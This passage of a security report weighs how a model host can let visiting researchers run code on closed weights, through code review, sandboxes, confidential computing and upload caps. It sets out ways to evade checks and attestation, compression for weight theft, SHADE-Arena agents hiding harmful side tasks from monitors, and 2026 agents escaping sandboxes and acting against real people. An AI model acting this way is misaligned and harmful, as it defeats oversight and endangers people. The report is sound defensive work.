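3. It looks for banned modules, including `socket` and `requests`, which contact other machines, and `ctypes`, which lets Python call compiled code directly.
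4. It compares the imports with a list of approved packages.

Some violations block the code and others only produce a warning in the log. The checks catch ordinary accidents, such as a script that deletes a folder or tries to download something during a run. Liu and colleagues' account of the system's security includes no test against code written to get past it.

A list of banned names is easy to get round in Python. The checker reads the names in the code, but Python works out what a name refers to only while the program runs. A program can therefore give a banned function a new name, or look it up with a string it builds as it runs. The list may also be incomplete. It bans `os.system` and `os.popen`, but the `os` module has other functions that start programs. A list of approved packages is harder to get round, but each approved package may be very large. PyTorch alone can read and write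 files and, with its safety check off, load files that run code.

A script can steal weights without calling any suspicious function. Saving a block of weights in a results file takes the same commands as saving a probe. A theorem published by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953 implies that no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever save weights in its output. Any automatic check will therefore miss some harmful programs, reject some harmless ones, or both.

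### Two people, a signed build and the run

A member of the host's staff then reads the code alongside the visitor's statement. Someone who knows the field will notice a probe script that reads all 100 layers when the statement mentions six, or a debugging line that writes weights to a shared folder. Honest visitors make mistakes like these, and reading the code is probably the best way to find them. But few reviewers will open the dozens of packages a script imports. Reviewers also tend to look only at what has changed since the last approved version, and ten small changes may add up to something they would never have approved all at once.

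A second person from outside the project also approves the same version with their own key, in case the first reviewer is tired, friendly with the visitor or bribed. This adds little if the second person approves whatever the first approved. The host can check for that by occasionally submitting a harmless program with a planted flaw and seeing who approves it.

Once both have approved, a build machine that no visitor can log in to packages the source and the pinned libraries as a container image, then hashes and signs it. The signature shows that nobody has altered the image since, but an attacker who controlled the build machine could have altered it before it was signed. Reproducible builds guard against this because the same source always produces exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild the image and compare hashes. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains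 that one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

Finally, the program that starts jobs on the model's machines checks each image's signature and refuses any image without a valid one. The host also has to block logins and notebook connections to running jobs, because a visitor could use them to change the code after approval. A different settings file can also change how an approved program behaves, so the host should record the hashes of input files too. This step guarantees that only the approved version runs, but that version may still contain something harmful that the reviewers missed.

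### The OpenMined trial

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested joint code approval with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied the model and the Institute supplied the test questions. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the Institute also provided the evaluation code. The design hid the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the Institute. Both could read the code, and the outside researcher could also see the model's architecture.

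Each side first provided a mock version of what it wanted to protect, with the same structure but invented contents. The researcher wrote the code using the mocks, and both organisations then reviewed and signed it. The code ran on a Microsoft Azure server with an NVIDIA H100 processor, inside a secure enclave, which is a protected part of a machine whose memory the hardware encrypts.

The enclave certified its software with measurements, which are hashes of each layer from the start-up code to the application. The hardware signed them with its own key, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the signatures. Each organisation could compare the measurements with the ones it expected before giving final approval. Only the researcher received the results, and the enclave then shut down and erased what remained.

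These certificates prove which code ran, but reviewers had to read the code to judge whether it was harmless. They potentially had a lot to review, since the researcher could import any outside package.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the model and questions, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The steps done by people took the rest, about 96 per cent of the time, even though the code was simple and nobody had anything to hide. Beers and Toner say that the run took under two hours, but OpenMined's own timing is more precise.

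The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, so the example host's model is more than 600 times bigger. The host's model would also need an enclave that spans 32 processors, and Trask and colleagues list leaks through the timing of communication between processors as an unsolved problem. The trial's code queried the model but did not study its activations. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledges that the trial did not show two organisations protecting real secrets.

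In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues report that in 2026 AVERI, an institute for auditing AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, in a setup that hid the evaluators' prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

The pilot's software also lets either side hide parts of its code from the other. It checks that the hidden parts call only elementary operations on an approved list, none of which sends data out. Visiting researchers might welcome this, because review otherwise shows their unpublished ideas to the host's staff, who may be working on the same question. But a host would need a much stricter list, since ordinary arithmetic can copy weights into a result.

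Even on this scale, the review was incomplete. AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect, because Google's software for running the model relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. Since the uninspected code was Google's, it put the evaluators' prompts at risk, not the weights. Trask and colleagues, some of whom work for Google or OpenMined, conclude that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs.

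### OpenSAFELY and England's health records

Health researchers have handled a similar problem on a larger scale with OpenSAFELY, a platform developed by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford. It lets researchers analyse the records of England's general practitioners (GPs) without seeing them. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, explain that researchers write their code on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes no real patients. According to *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England*, the code is sent to the real data only if it runs to completion and passes all the platform's tests. It then runs inside the data centres of the companies that store the records. Researchers see only results such as tables and graphs, which staff check before release. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of all the code that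 has run on real records.

The platform covers more than 99 per cent of England's population, or 58 million full patient records according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used it for more than 200 projects (OpenSAFELY, 2026).

Approval for an OpenSAFELY project comes early and takes weeks. Minutes from January 2026, published by OpenSAFELY, show that NHS England, which runs the health service, assesses the researcher and then the project, and that two advisory groups review each project. In 2026, applications for research on subjects other than COVID-19 closed on 30 April, and the Bennett Institute promised decisions by 31 May in *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non-COVID research from today* (2026). Each project costs £25,000. A host offering three-month visits would have to finish a similar process before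 the visitor arrives.

Once a project is approved, its code runs automatically, so researchers don't wait for someone to read each version. People check the results instead. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), two checkers review each request to release results, most checks take under 30 minutes, and researchers usually have an answer within seven days.

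OpenSAFELY is good evidence that many outsiders can do useful research on data they never see, but weak evidence for reading every script. It also has an advantage over a model host, because researchers select patients using a query language that Nab and colleagues designed to be readable without deep technical knowledge. A program that trains a sparse autoencoder is far harder to follow.

Dummy data is also less useful for studying model internals. A model with random weights can show whether the code runs, but its activations contain nothing to discover. A small open model would be a better stand-in, provided the host gives it the same interface as the closed model.

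### Reviewers for 40 visitors

Suppose that each of the example host's 40 visitors changes their code four times a day, and that each change takes the first reader 20 minutes and the second approver 10. Reviewing the 160 daily changes then takes 80 hours of staff time. If a person can read code attentively for five hours a day, the host needs 16 reviewers, or two for every five visitors.

| Changes per visitor per day | Changes per day | Hours of reading | Reviewers needed |
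|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 160 |

The last row is realistic for visitors who let an AI agent write their experiments, since an agent can produce a new version every ten minutes. Half an hour is also a modest assumption. Participants in the OpenMined trial took about that long to agree on one simple evaluation, with several people on the call. OpenSAFELY's checkers can work at a similar pace because they have much less to check. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) found a median of two release requests per project across 84 projects, though many of those were still running, while one of the example host's visitors would submit two changes in a morning.

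Waiting for approval is a bigger burden on visitors than reading the code is on the host. A three-month stay has about 60 working days, so a visitor who tries four versions a day can try about 240. If each version has to wait until the next morning for approval, the visitor can try only about 60.

The host can save reviewers a lot of reading by separating code from settings. Reviewers approve a program and a range for each setting, such as any layer from 1 to 100, and the visitor can change settings within those ranges without another review. If three of every four changes only affect settings, four reviewers are enough to review the rest, which most need careful reading.

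### How often reviewers find hidden behaviour

Evidence on how well human reviewers find flaws in code is old and mostly concerns accidental ones. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and others hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and on average they found about a third. More experienced developers did not reliably find more. The flaws were of well-known types, so a deliberately disguised flaw would presumably be harder to find.

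If two reviewers each independently caught a third of the flaws, together they would catch 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. In practice they would catch fewer, because both are likely to miss the same difficult ones.

AI reviewers are cheap enough to read every change. In 2025, Jonathan Kutasov and others tested them with SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents carry out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished harmful records from harmless ones with an AUROC of 87 per cent. In a separate part of the test, which used a weaker monitor, the most successful agent completed both tasks undetected 27 per cent of the time.

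The best action-only monitor in the 2026 study by Hollinsworth and colleagues scored higher, but on different tasks, so the two results don't show how much monitors improved in a year. In that study, a probe beat a strong language model reading the transcripts at a strict alarm threshold, by a margin that implies the language model missed at least a quarter of the bad steps.

Both tests also gave the monitor an easier job than a host's code reviewers would have. The monitors saw each step an agent took, whereas a code reviewer has to predict what a program will do. The agents had only one attempt at each task, while a malicious visitor has months to learn what reviewers question and what they let through. A host should therefore expect review to catch most careless mistakes and some attacks. Review is worth doing for this, and the record of who submitted and approved each program will discourage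 some people from attempting an attack. But the weights should stay safe even if a reviewer approves a harmful program.

### What review does to the four projects

Review suits the deception probe because the script is short and uses standard operations. After the first approval, most changes are to layers, transcripts and training settings, so the visitors might need a new review once a week.

Review is also practical for the sparse autoencoder project, because a few hours of waiting matters little when a training job runs for days. A visitor testing new types of autoencoder will need a review for each design, but probably not several a day. Review doesn't make the 4 GB result any safer to release, because reading the training script doesn't show what the finished numbers contain.

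A specialist has to review the attention project's GPU kernel, because checks written for Python don't cover it. The reviewer must work out which addresses in device memory the kernel can reach, and this may take a day even for 200 lines of code. The visitors can develop the kernel on an open model and submit it for review once it works. If the host has only one person who can read such code, the project will stop whenever that person is away.

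Reviewing code before it runs slows weight analysis the most, because researchers often decide what to run next from the last result. For example, a visitor might plot the singular values of one matrix, notice something odd, and write a few more lines to investigate. A visitor working in a notebook might run 50 blocks of code in a day. At half an hour per block, reviewing that day's work would take 25 hours of staff time. Reviewers would also have little basis for judging whether the code is safe, because the project itself requires programs that read every weight.

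Because only approved versions may run, visitors can't use a live notebook on the closed model. They could explore in notebooks on an open model and turn whatever they find into a script for the closed one. This lets them test whether a known pattern recurs, but it doesn't help them notice a pattern that exists only in the closed model, which may be why they applied to visit.

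## Running researchers' code in a sandbox

Even careful reviewers will sometimes approve a harmful program, so the host also needs to limit what a program can do while it runs. The usual tool is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls which files a program can open and which machines it can contact. Web browsers run code from websites in sandboxes, and cloud companies do the same with customers' programs, with everything worth protecting kept outside the sandbox.

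Research on model internals needs a model to work on, and if the host puts the weights in the sandbox, the visitor's code can read them. The sandbox then has to keep the weights in while letting results out. A host should therefore decide where the weights will be before deciding how strong the sandbox needs to be.

### Keeping code and weights together or apart

In a shared layout, the visitor's code and the weights are in the same sandbox. An experiment runs like this:

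1. The host starts a sandbox on the machines that hold the model and blocks its network connections.
2. The visitor's program loads the weights, or attaches itself to a copy that is already in memory.
3. The program runs the experiment and can read anything in the model's memory along the way.
4. It writes its results to a folder, which the host checks before releasing anything.

Visitors can use their existing scripts, write their own GPU kernels and read any weight. A malicious program can do the same and hide weights among its results, so only the sandbox's outer boundary and the check on results can stop it from leaking them.

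In a split layout, the weights are on a model machine that runs only the host's code. (For the example model, this "machine" would be several servers with 32 graphics processors between them.) The visitor's code runs on a research machine nearby:

1. The host's server program loads the weights on the model machine, where no visitor can log in or store files.
2. The visitor's program starts in a sandbox on the research machine. Its only connection is to the server program.
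3. It sends a text and a list of the layers it wants to read or change.
4. The server runs the model and sends back the activations at those layers. If the visitor wants to change a layer, the server pauses there.
5. The visitor's program calculates new activations and returns them. The server checks that they are numbers and that there are the right number of them, then continues the run.
6. The host checks the results before they leave the facility.

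Code that breaks out of this sandbox reaches a machine with no weights on it. It could still expose other visitors' activations and results, but stealing the model would also require exploiting a flaw in the server program. The host can make such a flaw harder to find by keeping the program small and having it accept only a simple data format, unlike the engines that loaded pickled messages.

The split layout relies on RAND's observation that most uses of a model's weights don't require flexible access to all of them. Visitors who receive activations will still learn the model's width and number of layers, which are part of its architecture. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

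Capping the traffic between the two machines gives only limited protection. The autoencoder project has a good reason to receive 10 TB of activations, five times the size of the weights, so an attacker who took over the server program could send out the whole model without exceeding the cap. The host therefore has to rely on the server program being correct, and it also has to follow the rule from the fixed query interface that visitors may read and change activations only between whole layers.

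### Traffic and delay when code changes every layer

The split layout is slowest for methods that change activations at every layer. Suppose a visitor trains a small network to rewrite the activations at all 100 layers of the example model. Each activation takes 20 KB, so each token requires sending 2 MB to the research machine and 2 MB back. That adds up to 40 GB for a 10,000-token text. A 100-gigabit-per-second network link carries 12.5 GB per second, so the transfers add 3.2 seconds per text, or 53 minutes for a thousand texts.

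| Method, on a text of 10,000 tokens | Data crossing the link | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Read one layer | 200 MB | 0.016 seconds |
| Read all 100 layers | 20 GB | 1.6 seconds |
| Rewrite all 100 layers with the visitor's code | 40 GB | 3.2 seconds |
| Rewrite only 50 directions at each layer | 200 MB | 0.016 seconds |
| Add a fixed direction at each layer | 2 MB, sent once | Almost none |

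The last two rows show how the host can avoid most of the traffic. For ordinary steering, the visitor sends one direction per layer and the server adds it during the run. If a method changes only 50 directions in a layer, the visitor can upload those directions beforehand. The server then sends 50 numbers (100 bytes) per token and receives 50 back.

Delay is a bigger problem when the model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time and each token needs 100 exchanges in sequence. The activations cross in a couple of microseconds, but passing them between programs takes longer. If each exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds, a model that normally needs 20 milliseconds per token would need 30. If the visitor's Python code takes a millisecond per layer, the model would need 120 milliseconds per token, six times as long as normal. Over an internet connection with a delay of 50 milliseconds,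 each token would take five seconds and a 500-token answer about 42 minutes, so the research machine has to be in the same building. The model's 32 processors are also idle during these pauses, unless the server uses them to process other visitors' requests.

Reading internals is slow in the shared layout too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) explains that fast inference software records the instructions for producing one token and replays them on the graphics processor with a single command. Researchers usually read activations with hooks, small Python functions that run at each layer. Hooks don't run during a replay, so the software has to send every operation separately. In one set of the paper's timings, this took 3.6 times as long, and the hooks themselves added almost nothing. A server that pauses at every layer would have the same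 problem, so the split layout mainly adds the delay of the link to a method that is already slow.

### Walls from containers to whole machines

In the shared layout, the sandbox protects the weights, while in the split layout it mostly protects visitors from one another and the rest of the facility from visitors.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on sandboxes for AI coding agents, distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with the machine it runs on from its boundary with the network. A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the machine it runs on very well but doesn't protect the data inside the sandbox at all. Most of the walls below strengthen the boundary with the machine, so the host has to close the network separately.

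Containers are the form of isolation with the least overhead. They start in seconds, barely slow programs down, and run custom GPU kernels unchanged. They also stop visitors from overwriting each other's files and block simple attacks. But they share the machine's operating-system kernel, including the graphics driver, which is why escapes like those through NVIDIA's container toolkit are so damaging. Prasakis considers containers weaker than small virtual machines.

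System-call filters reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach. A program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call, and a filter such as Linux's seccomp permits only those on a list. Filtering barely slows programs, but someone has to write the list, and a visitor's program may crash when a new library makes a call that isn't on it.

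Filters help less with GPU kernels. Programs control a GPU mainly through one general-purpose system call, ioctl, which points to a block of memory containing the details. Seccomp can't read that block, so a host that allows GPU work has to let the call through largely unchecked. Google's gVisor sandbox does better because it handles system calls in its own program and forwards only the GPU commands it recognises. Those commands still reach the real driver, so a flaw in how the driver handles them remains dangerous.

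Small virtual machines, or microVMs, each have their own stripped-down kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the program that runs the microVM, called the virtual machine monitor, which has a much smaller attack surface. Amazon uses a microVM called Firecracker for two cloud services that run customers' code, according to Prasakis. MicroVMs start in a fraction of a second and slow most programs only slightly.

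Graphics processors (GPUs) make microVMs harder to use. Firecracker does not support them, so the host needs a different virtual machine monitor that can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The driver then runs inside the visitor's virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits it gains control of a machine they were already using. Custom GPU kernels run at nearly full speed, but nobody else can use the GPU until the virtual machine shuts down, even if the GPU is idle.

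If each visitor has their own physical machine, visitors can't use side channels, leftover memory or Rowhammer against one another, and their GPU kernels run at full speed. In the shared layout, this would take 1,280 processors for 40 visitors, as calculated earlier. In the split layout, each visitor might need only one processor on their research machine, so the host could manage with 72, including the 32 that run the model. The host should still give each visitor a virtual machine that takes up all of the hardware, because someone with direct control of a physical machine may be able to alter its firmware, the low-level software built into its components. Altered firmware can survive a fresh installation of the operating system and affect the next visitor.

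Partitioning is a cheaper way to share a processor. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits some data-centre processors into up to seven parts, each with its own computing units and memory. GPU kernels run unchanged if they fit, but a seventh of an 80 GB processor has only about 10 GB. Training usually stores four 4-byte values for each of the example autoencoder's two billion numbers, or about 32 GB in total, so a visitor training it would need half the processor.

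The separation isn't complete either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, cites 2023 work on isolation problems in MIG. The researchers found that the parts of the GPU shared a cache of address translations, which two programs could use to signal to each other. This is most worrying in the shared layout, where a program that can see the weights might signal to one allowed to send out data.

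However the host isolates visitors' code, it has to erase what each visitor leaves behind. On a research machine, the host deletes the virtual machine, wipes its disk, overwrites the graphics processor's memory and clears its registers, which takes a few minutes at most. In the shared layout, the host should also reload the model, because the visitor's code could have altered the weights or left a program running beside them. Reading 2 TB at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, so 20 changes of visitor a day would leave the 32 processors idle for more than five hours. In the split layout, the model stays loaded, and the server only has to delete the last visitor's prompts and activations. Erasure doesn't limit which GPU kernels visitors can run, but they can't keep data in the processor's memory between sessions.

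### What failed in the 2026 agent incidents

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started out in sandboxes. According to OpenAI, each test run had its own container and separate network controls. Two agents took control of the virtual machines underneath their containers. The network controls blocked one of them from the internet, but it got out through a shared service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the flaws in the service as previously unknown. Agents had also used the service to leave messages for one another. Staff who saw early signs of trouble in May and June did not stop the tests. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk and untrusted code, applies two independent layers of network control, and is isolating, restricting or replacing shared services.

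If a host builds each visitor's packages into a signed image beforehand, it doesn't need a package service while experiments run. Any other service that sandboxes share, such as storage or logging, needs the same protection as the outer boundary.

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This was a different kind of failure because the agents had not broken through any barrier. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

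### What confidential computing protects against

Sandboxes protect a machine from the code running on it, while confidential computing protects code and data from whoever operates the machine. The OpenMined trial used one form of confidential computing, a secure enclave. The processor holds the key to the enclave's encrypted memory, so even an administrator can't read the data while a program works on it. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine in the same way.

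Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to load a closed model into an enclave:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, which can then sit in ordinary storage.
2. The enclave starts, and the hardware signs an attestation document. It contains hashes of the enclave's software and a temporary public key.
3. A key-management service checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If they match, it uses the temporary key to encrypt the key to the weights, and sends the result to the enclave.
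4. The enclave unlocks the weights and loads the model.

This design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the machine, the network and the storage. It would suit a neutral host that holds weights for several developers, since the developers would not have to trust its administrators. It would also protect the weights from an intruder who gained root on the machine.

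Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from code inside the enclave, where they are decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require the enclave's program to use the weights only as needed to run the model. For the two highest security levels, they repeat RAND's requirement that developers specify the code in advance, audit it and sign it. They have in mind a general-purpose program that loads and runs many different models and rarely changes, whereas the example host's visitors change their code 160 times a day. Their paper mentions interpretability research as another use of confidential computing but leaves it out of scope.

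The attention project shows how badly the two fit together. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say one flaw that could break an enclave is a way for an attacker to load an extra program onto the accelerator (such as a graphics processor) and read confidential memory from there. The visitors would be asking the host to load such a program on purpose. Giving them full control of a confidential virtual machine would be worse because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out, the machine also has the privileges to configure the graphics processor.

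One response is to isolate each party's code inside the enclave. An ordinary confidential virtual machine treats everything inside it as trustworthy. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts each party's code in its own WebAssembly sandbox, where a program can use only the functions it has permission to call. A manifest lists the participants and the data that may pass between them, and the hardware includes it in the attestation, so nobody can change it later. The effect on running time ranged from almost none to about double, depending on how a program used memory. Thijsman and colleagues have applied for a patent on the design. Their prototype runs on AMD's server processors, and WebAssembly doesn't run custom GPU kernels, so it would cover little of the work at the example host.

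Confidential computing is simpler to use with the split layout. The host's server program and the weights go in the enclave, and visitors' code stays outside, where the design already allows for attackers. The server program also changes rarely enough for a thorough audit.

### The cost of confidential graphics processors

NVIDIA's recent data-centre processors extend the protection to GPU work. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), existing GPU kernels run on them without changes. The main slowdowns come from encrypting all data passing between the CPU and GPU, and from a delay each time a kernel starts.

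Confidential computing slows the reading of activations more than it slows ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing, report a test that Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, ran on Tinfoil's platform. The test used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 processors. Confidential computing typically adds 5 to 7 per cent to the time ordinary inference takes, but it added 33 to 38 per cent with hooks attached. Hooks stop the software from replaying recorded instructions, which leads to far more encrypted messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could reduce the extra time by replaying the layers that have no hooks. Even without that improvement, the extra time is small compared with the 3.6-fold slowdown that visitors already face when the recordings are off.

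The published tests don't cover a model that fills 32 processors. The older H100 doesn't encrypt the links between processors, so software has to route their traffic through the central processor to keep it confidential. Newer processors such as the B200 encrypt those links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested eight B200s in a single machine. It did not test traffic between machines, which it calls harder to protect, or whether the protection resists attack.

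Enclaves also switch off the breakpoints, traces and performance counters that researchers use to find out why a GPU kernel crashes or runs slowly, so visitors would have to debug their code on an open model first.

### Attacks on confidential hardware

Attestation is reliable only if the keys that sign it stay secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from both AMD and Intel processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, placed a device between a server and its DDR5 memory to read the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which let them work out the secret key used to certify a machine.

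With that key, they could make an unprotected machine look like an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while running GPU work without protection. Intel has indicated that an update to existing processors can't fix the encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for its processors because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

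*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that extracts the secret from which each AMD EPYC Milan chip derives its signing keys, without physical access to the machine. Milan was the first generation of AMD processors to offer the company's current confidential virtual machines. An attacker with this secret can forge a report that appears to come from fully updated firmware. The attack requires full control of the machine's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard. Shen and Qin have published their code.

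Both attacks help the machine's operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, and neither starts from a visitor's sandbox. A developer who sends weights to a neutral host should therefore check attestation reports and also ask whether the server rooms are locked and who has the keys.

These attacks could help a visitor only if the host gives visitors full control of physical Milan machines. A visitor could then extract the chip's secret, forge a report for a fake enclave and request the key to the weights. The host can prevent this by releasing the key only to a list of particular processors in the model's own room. Chuang and colleagues describe such a list as a stricter alternative to checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre. The key service should also reject old versions of the enclave's software once someone finds a flaw in them. Otherwise, as Pattern Labs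 and Anthropic warn, an attacker could start an old version and break into it.

### The four projects in each layout

The deception probe works well in the split layout. A million activations take less than two seconds to cross the link, and even the 1.8 TB for the strongest probes takes under three minutes. Visitors can then train their probes with any software they like. For the test on a model that hides a goal, the server would train an add-on at their request and keep it on the model machine. In the shared layout, the same project would give a short, ordinary script access to 2 TB of weights it doesn't need.

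The sparse autoencoder needs 10 TB of activations, which take about 13 minutes to transfer, much less time than training will take. Once the activations are on the research machine, training no longer occupies the model's processors, and the visitors can design any kind of autoencoder they want. The split layout also makes the 4 GB result less dangerous, because a program that has never had access to the weights can't hide them in its output, though it could still hide about 200,000 raw activations there. In the shared layout, each released file could contain 4 GB of weights, or 0.2 per cent of the model.

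Only the shared layout lets the attention project's GPU kernel read the patterns as the model computes them, but it also lets the kernel read the weights. Sending the patterns to a research machine would move 1 TB per text, which takes 80 seconds. The visitors' kernel could instead rebuild the patterns on the research machine from the queries and keys, the two short lists for each token that a head uses to calculate its pattern. If each list has 100 numbers, all the queries and keys for a text come to 40 GB, which takes about three seconds to send.

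This shortcut breaks the rule that visitors may read only between whole layers. A layer produces its queries and keys by multiplying rescaled activations by two weight matrices, so a visitor who had the activations as well as the queries and keys could solve for both matrices. Across 100 layers, these matrices contain 20 billion numbers, or 2 per cent of the weights. The host could let each project read only the activations or only the queries and keys, but it would also have to stop projects from pooling their data.

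Weight analysis can't work in the split layout, because visitors' code never sees the weights there. In the shared layout, it doesn't need a running model, so the host can run it on a single machine with no network connection. The host can also load only the weights the analysis needs. If the visitors want to compare one kind of matrix across all 100 layers, the sandbox needs only 100 matrices of 200 MB each. That is 20 GB, or 1 per cent of the weights, and a program that escaped would get only that much. If the visitors later ask for a different set, the host can erase the sandbox before loading the new matrices.

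## Limiting what leaves the facility

Even after a program has read the weights, their size makes them hard to get out of the facility. The example model takes up 2 TB, whereas the probe, attention and weight-analysis projects each need to export only a few megabytes. A host can therefore cap outgoing data at a level that lets these results out but keeps the model in, even if a visitor's code has escaped its sandbox and taken over every machine inside.

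### How a cap works

In the 2024 Redwood Research essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt argues that the size of the weights gives defenders an advantage they don't have with emails or source code. An attacker can send out a stolen password in a moment but would need days or years to send out the weights.

The simplest cap is a device on the only cable that carries data out of the facility. It counts bytes and stops passing them on once the day's allowance is used up. It doesn't need to recognise weights, so encrypting or disguising them doesn't help an attacker. Visitors and model servers can't log in to it, so an attacker who controls all of them still faces the same limit.

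Redwood Research adds several safeguards. The host can split the signal in the fibre so that separate monitors count the same data, and build some of the monitors from different hardware in case one supplier's parts contain a hidden flaw. It can also choose a cable too slow to carry the weights out quickly. An allowance of 1 GB a day needs only about 93 kilobits per second, less than twice the speed of an old telephone modem. Incoming data can arrive at full speed on one-way cables, so visitors can still bring in transcripts and software.

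Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave upload limits about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful defence. He was considering a company that sells access to its model and must send answers to all its customers. A research facility sends out far less data, so it can set a much tighter limit, and his estimates are probably too low for it.

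*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic limits egress, meaning outgoing data, to protect its model weights. The paper cites the company's May 2025 announcement of stronger security measures but gives no figure for the limit. One coauthor works at Anthropic.

### The arithmetic with 40 visitors

At 1 GB a day for the whole facility, 2 TB takes 2,000 days to leave, or about five and a half years. If the host gives each of its 40 visitors 1 GB a day, an attacker who controls all their accounts needs 50 days. The cap should therefore cover the whole facility, as RAND's quotas do, and the host can divide the total among projects.

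Thieves can also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could shrink weights stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, like the example model's, by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. The lower figure is based on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which they compressed about 14 times, to 1.15 bits per weight. After some further training, the compressed model scored 54.9 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5 for the original. A model with seven billion weights lost 22 points when compressed about 11 times, although it received much less further training.

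The higher figures are less certain because Brown and colleagues did not fully evaluate the compressed 70-billion-weight model. They based the figures on how closely its weights matched the originals. Those measurements suggest that larger models compress better, so a host should not assume that 14 is the maximum.

At 1.15 bits per weight, the example model takes up 144 GB. The table shows how long an attacker using the whole allowance would need to move a copy out of the facility.

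| Cap on the whole facility | 2 TB, uncompressed | 144 GB, compressed 14 times | 20 GB, compressed 100 times (unproven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB a day (1 GB per visitor) | 50 days | 3.6 days | Half a day |
| 1 GB a day | 5.5 years | 144 days | 20 days |
| 55 MB a day (20 GB a year) | 100 years | 7 years | 1 year |
| 20 MB a day | 274 years | 20 years | 2.7 years |

A cap of 1 GB a day would let out 365 GB a year, or about two and a half compressed copies of the 2 TB file. RAND's example of a cap at 1 per cent of the weights per year, 20 GB here, would let out about a seventh of a compressed copy. If someone achieved 100-fold compression, RAND's cap would let out the whole model in a year.

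It's safer to decide first how much a thief could get, then calculate the cap from that. Suppose the host will keep the model for two years and wants to let out at most a tenth of a compressed copy, 14.4 GB, in that time. The cap is then about 20 MB a day in total, or half a megabyte per visitor. That's enough for about 160 pages of plain text or 25 probes, but not for one high-quality image.

Because the cap is a total, it also limits thefts that the host never detects. Monitoring shortens the time an attacker has. Brown and colleagues estimate the length of a theft by dividing the compressed size of the model by the data the attacker can send each day. For a facility with a cap, their formula can be adapted to T = S / (U × s), where T is the length of the theft in days, S is the compressed size, U is the daily cap and s is the share of outgoing data that the attacker can use without spoiling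 the honest results around it. If the host has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

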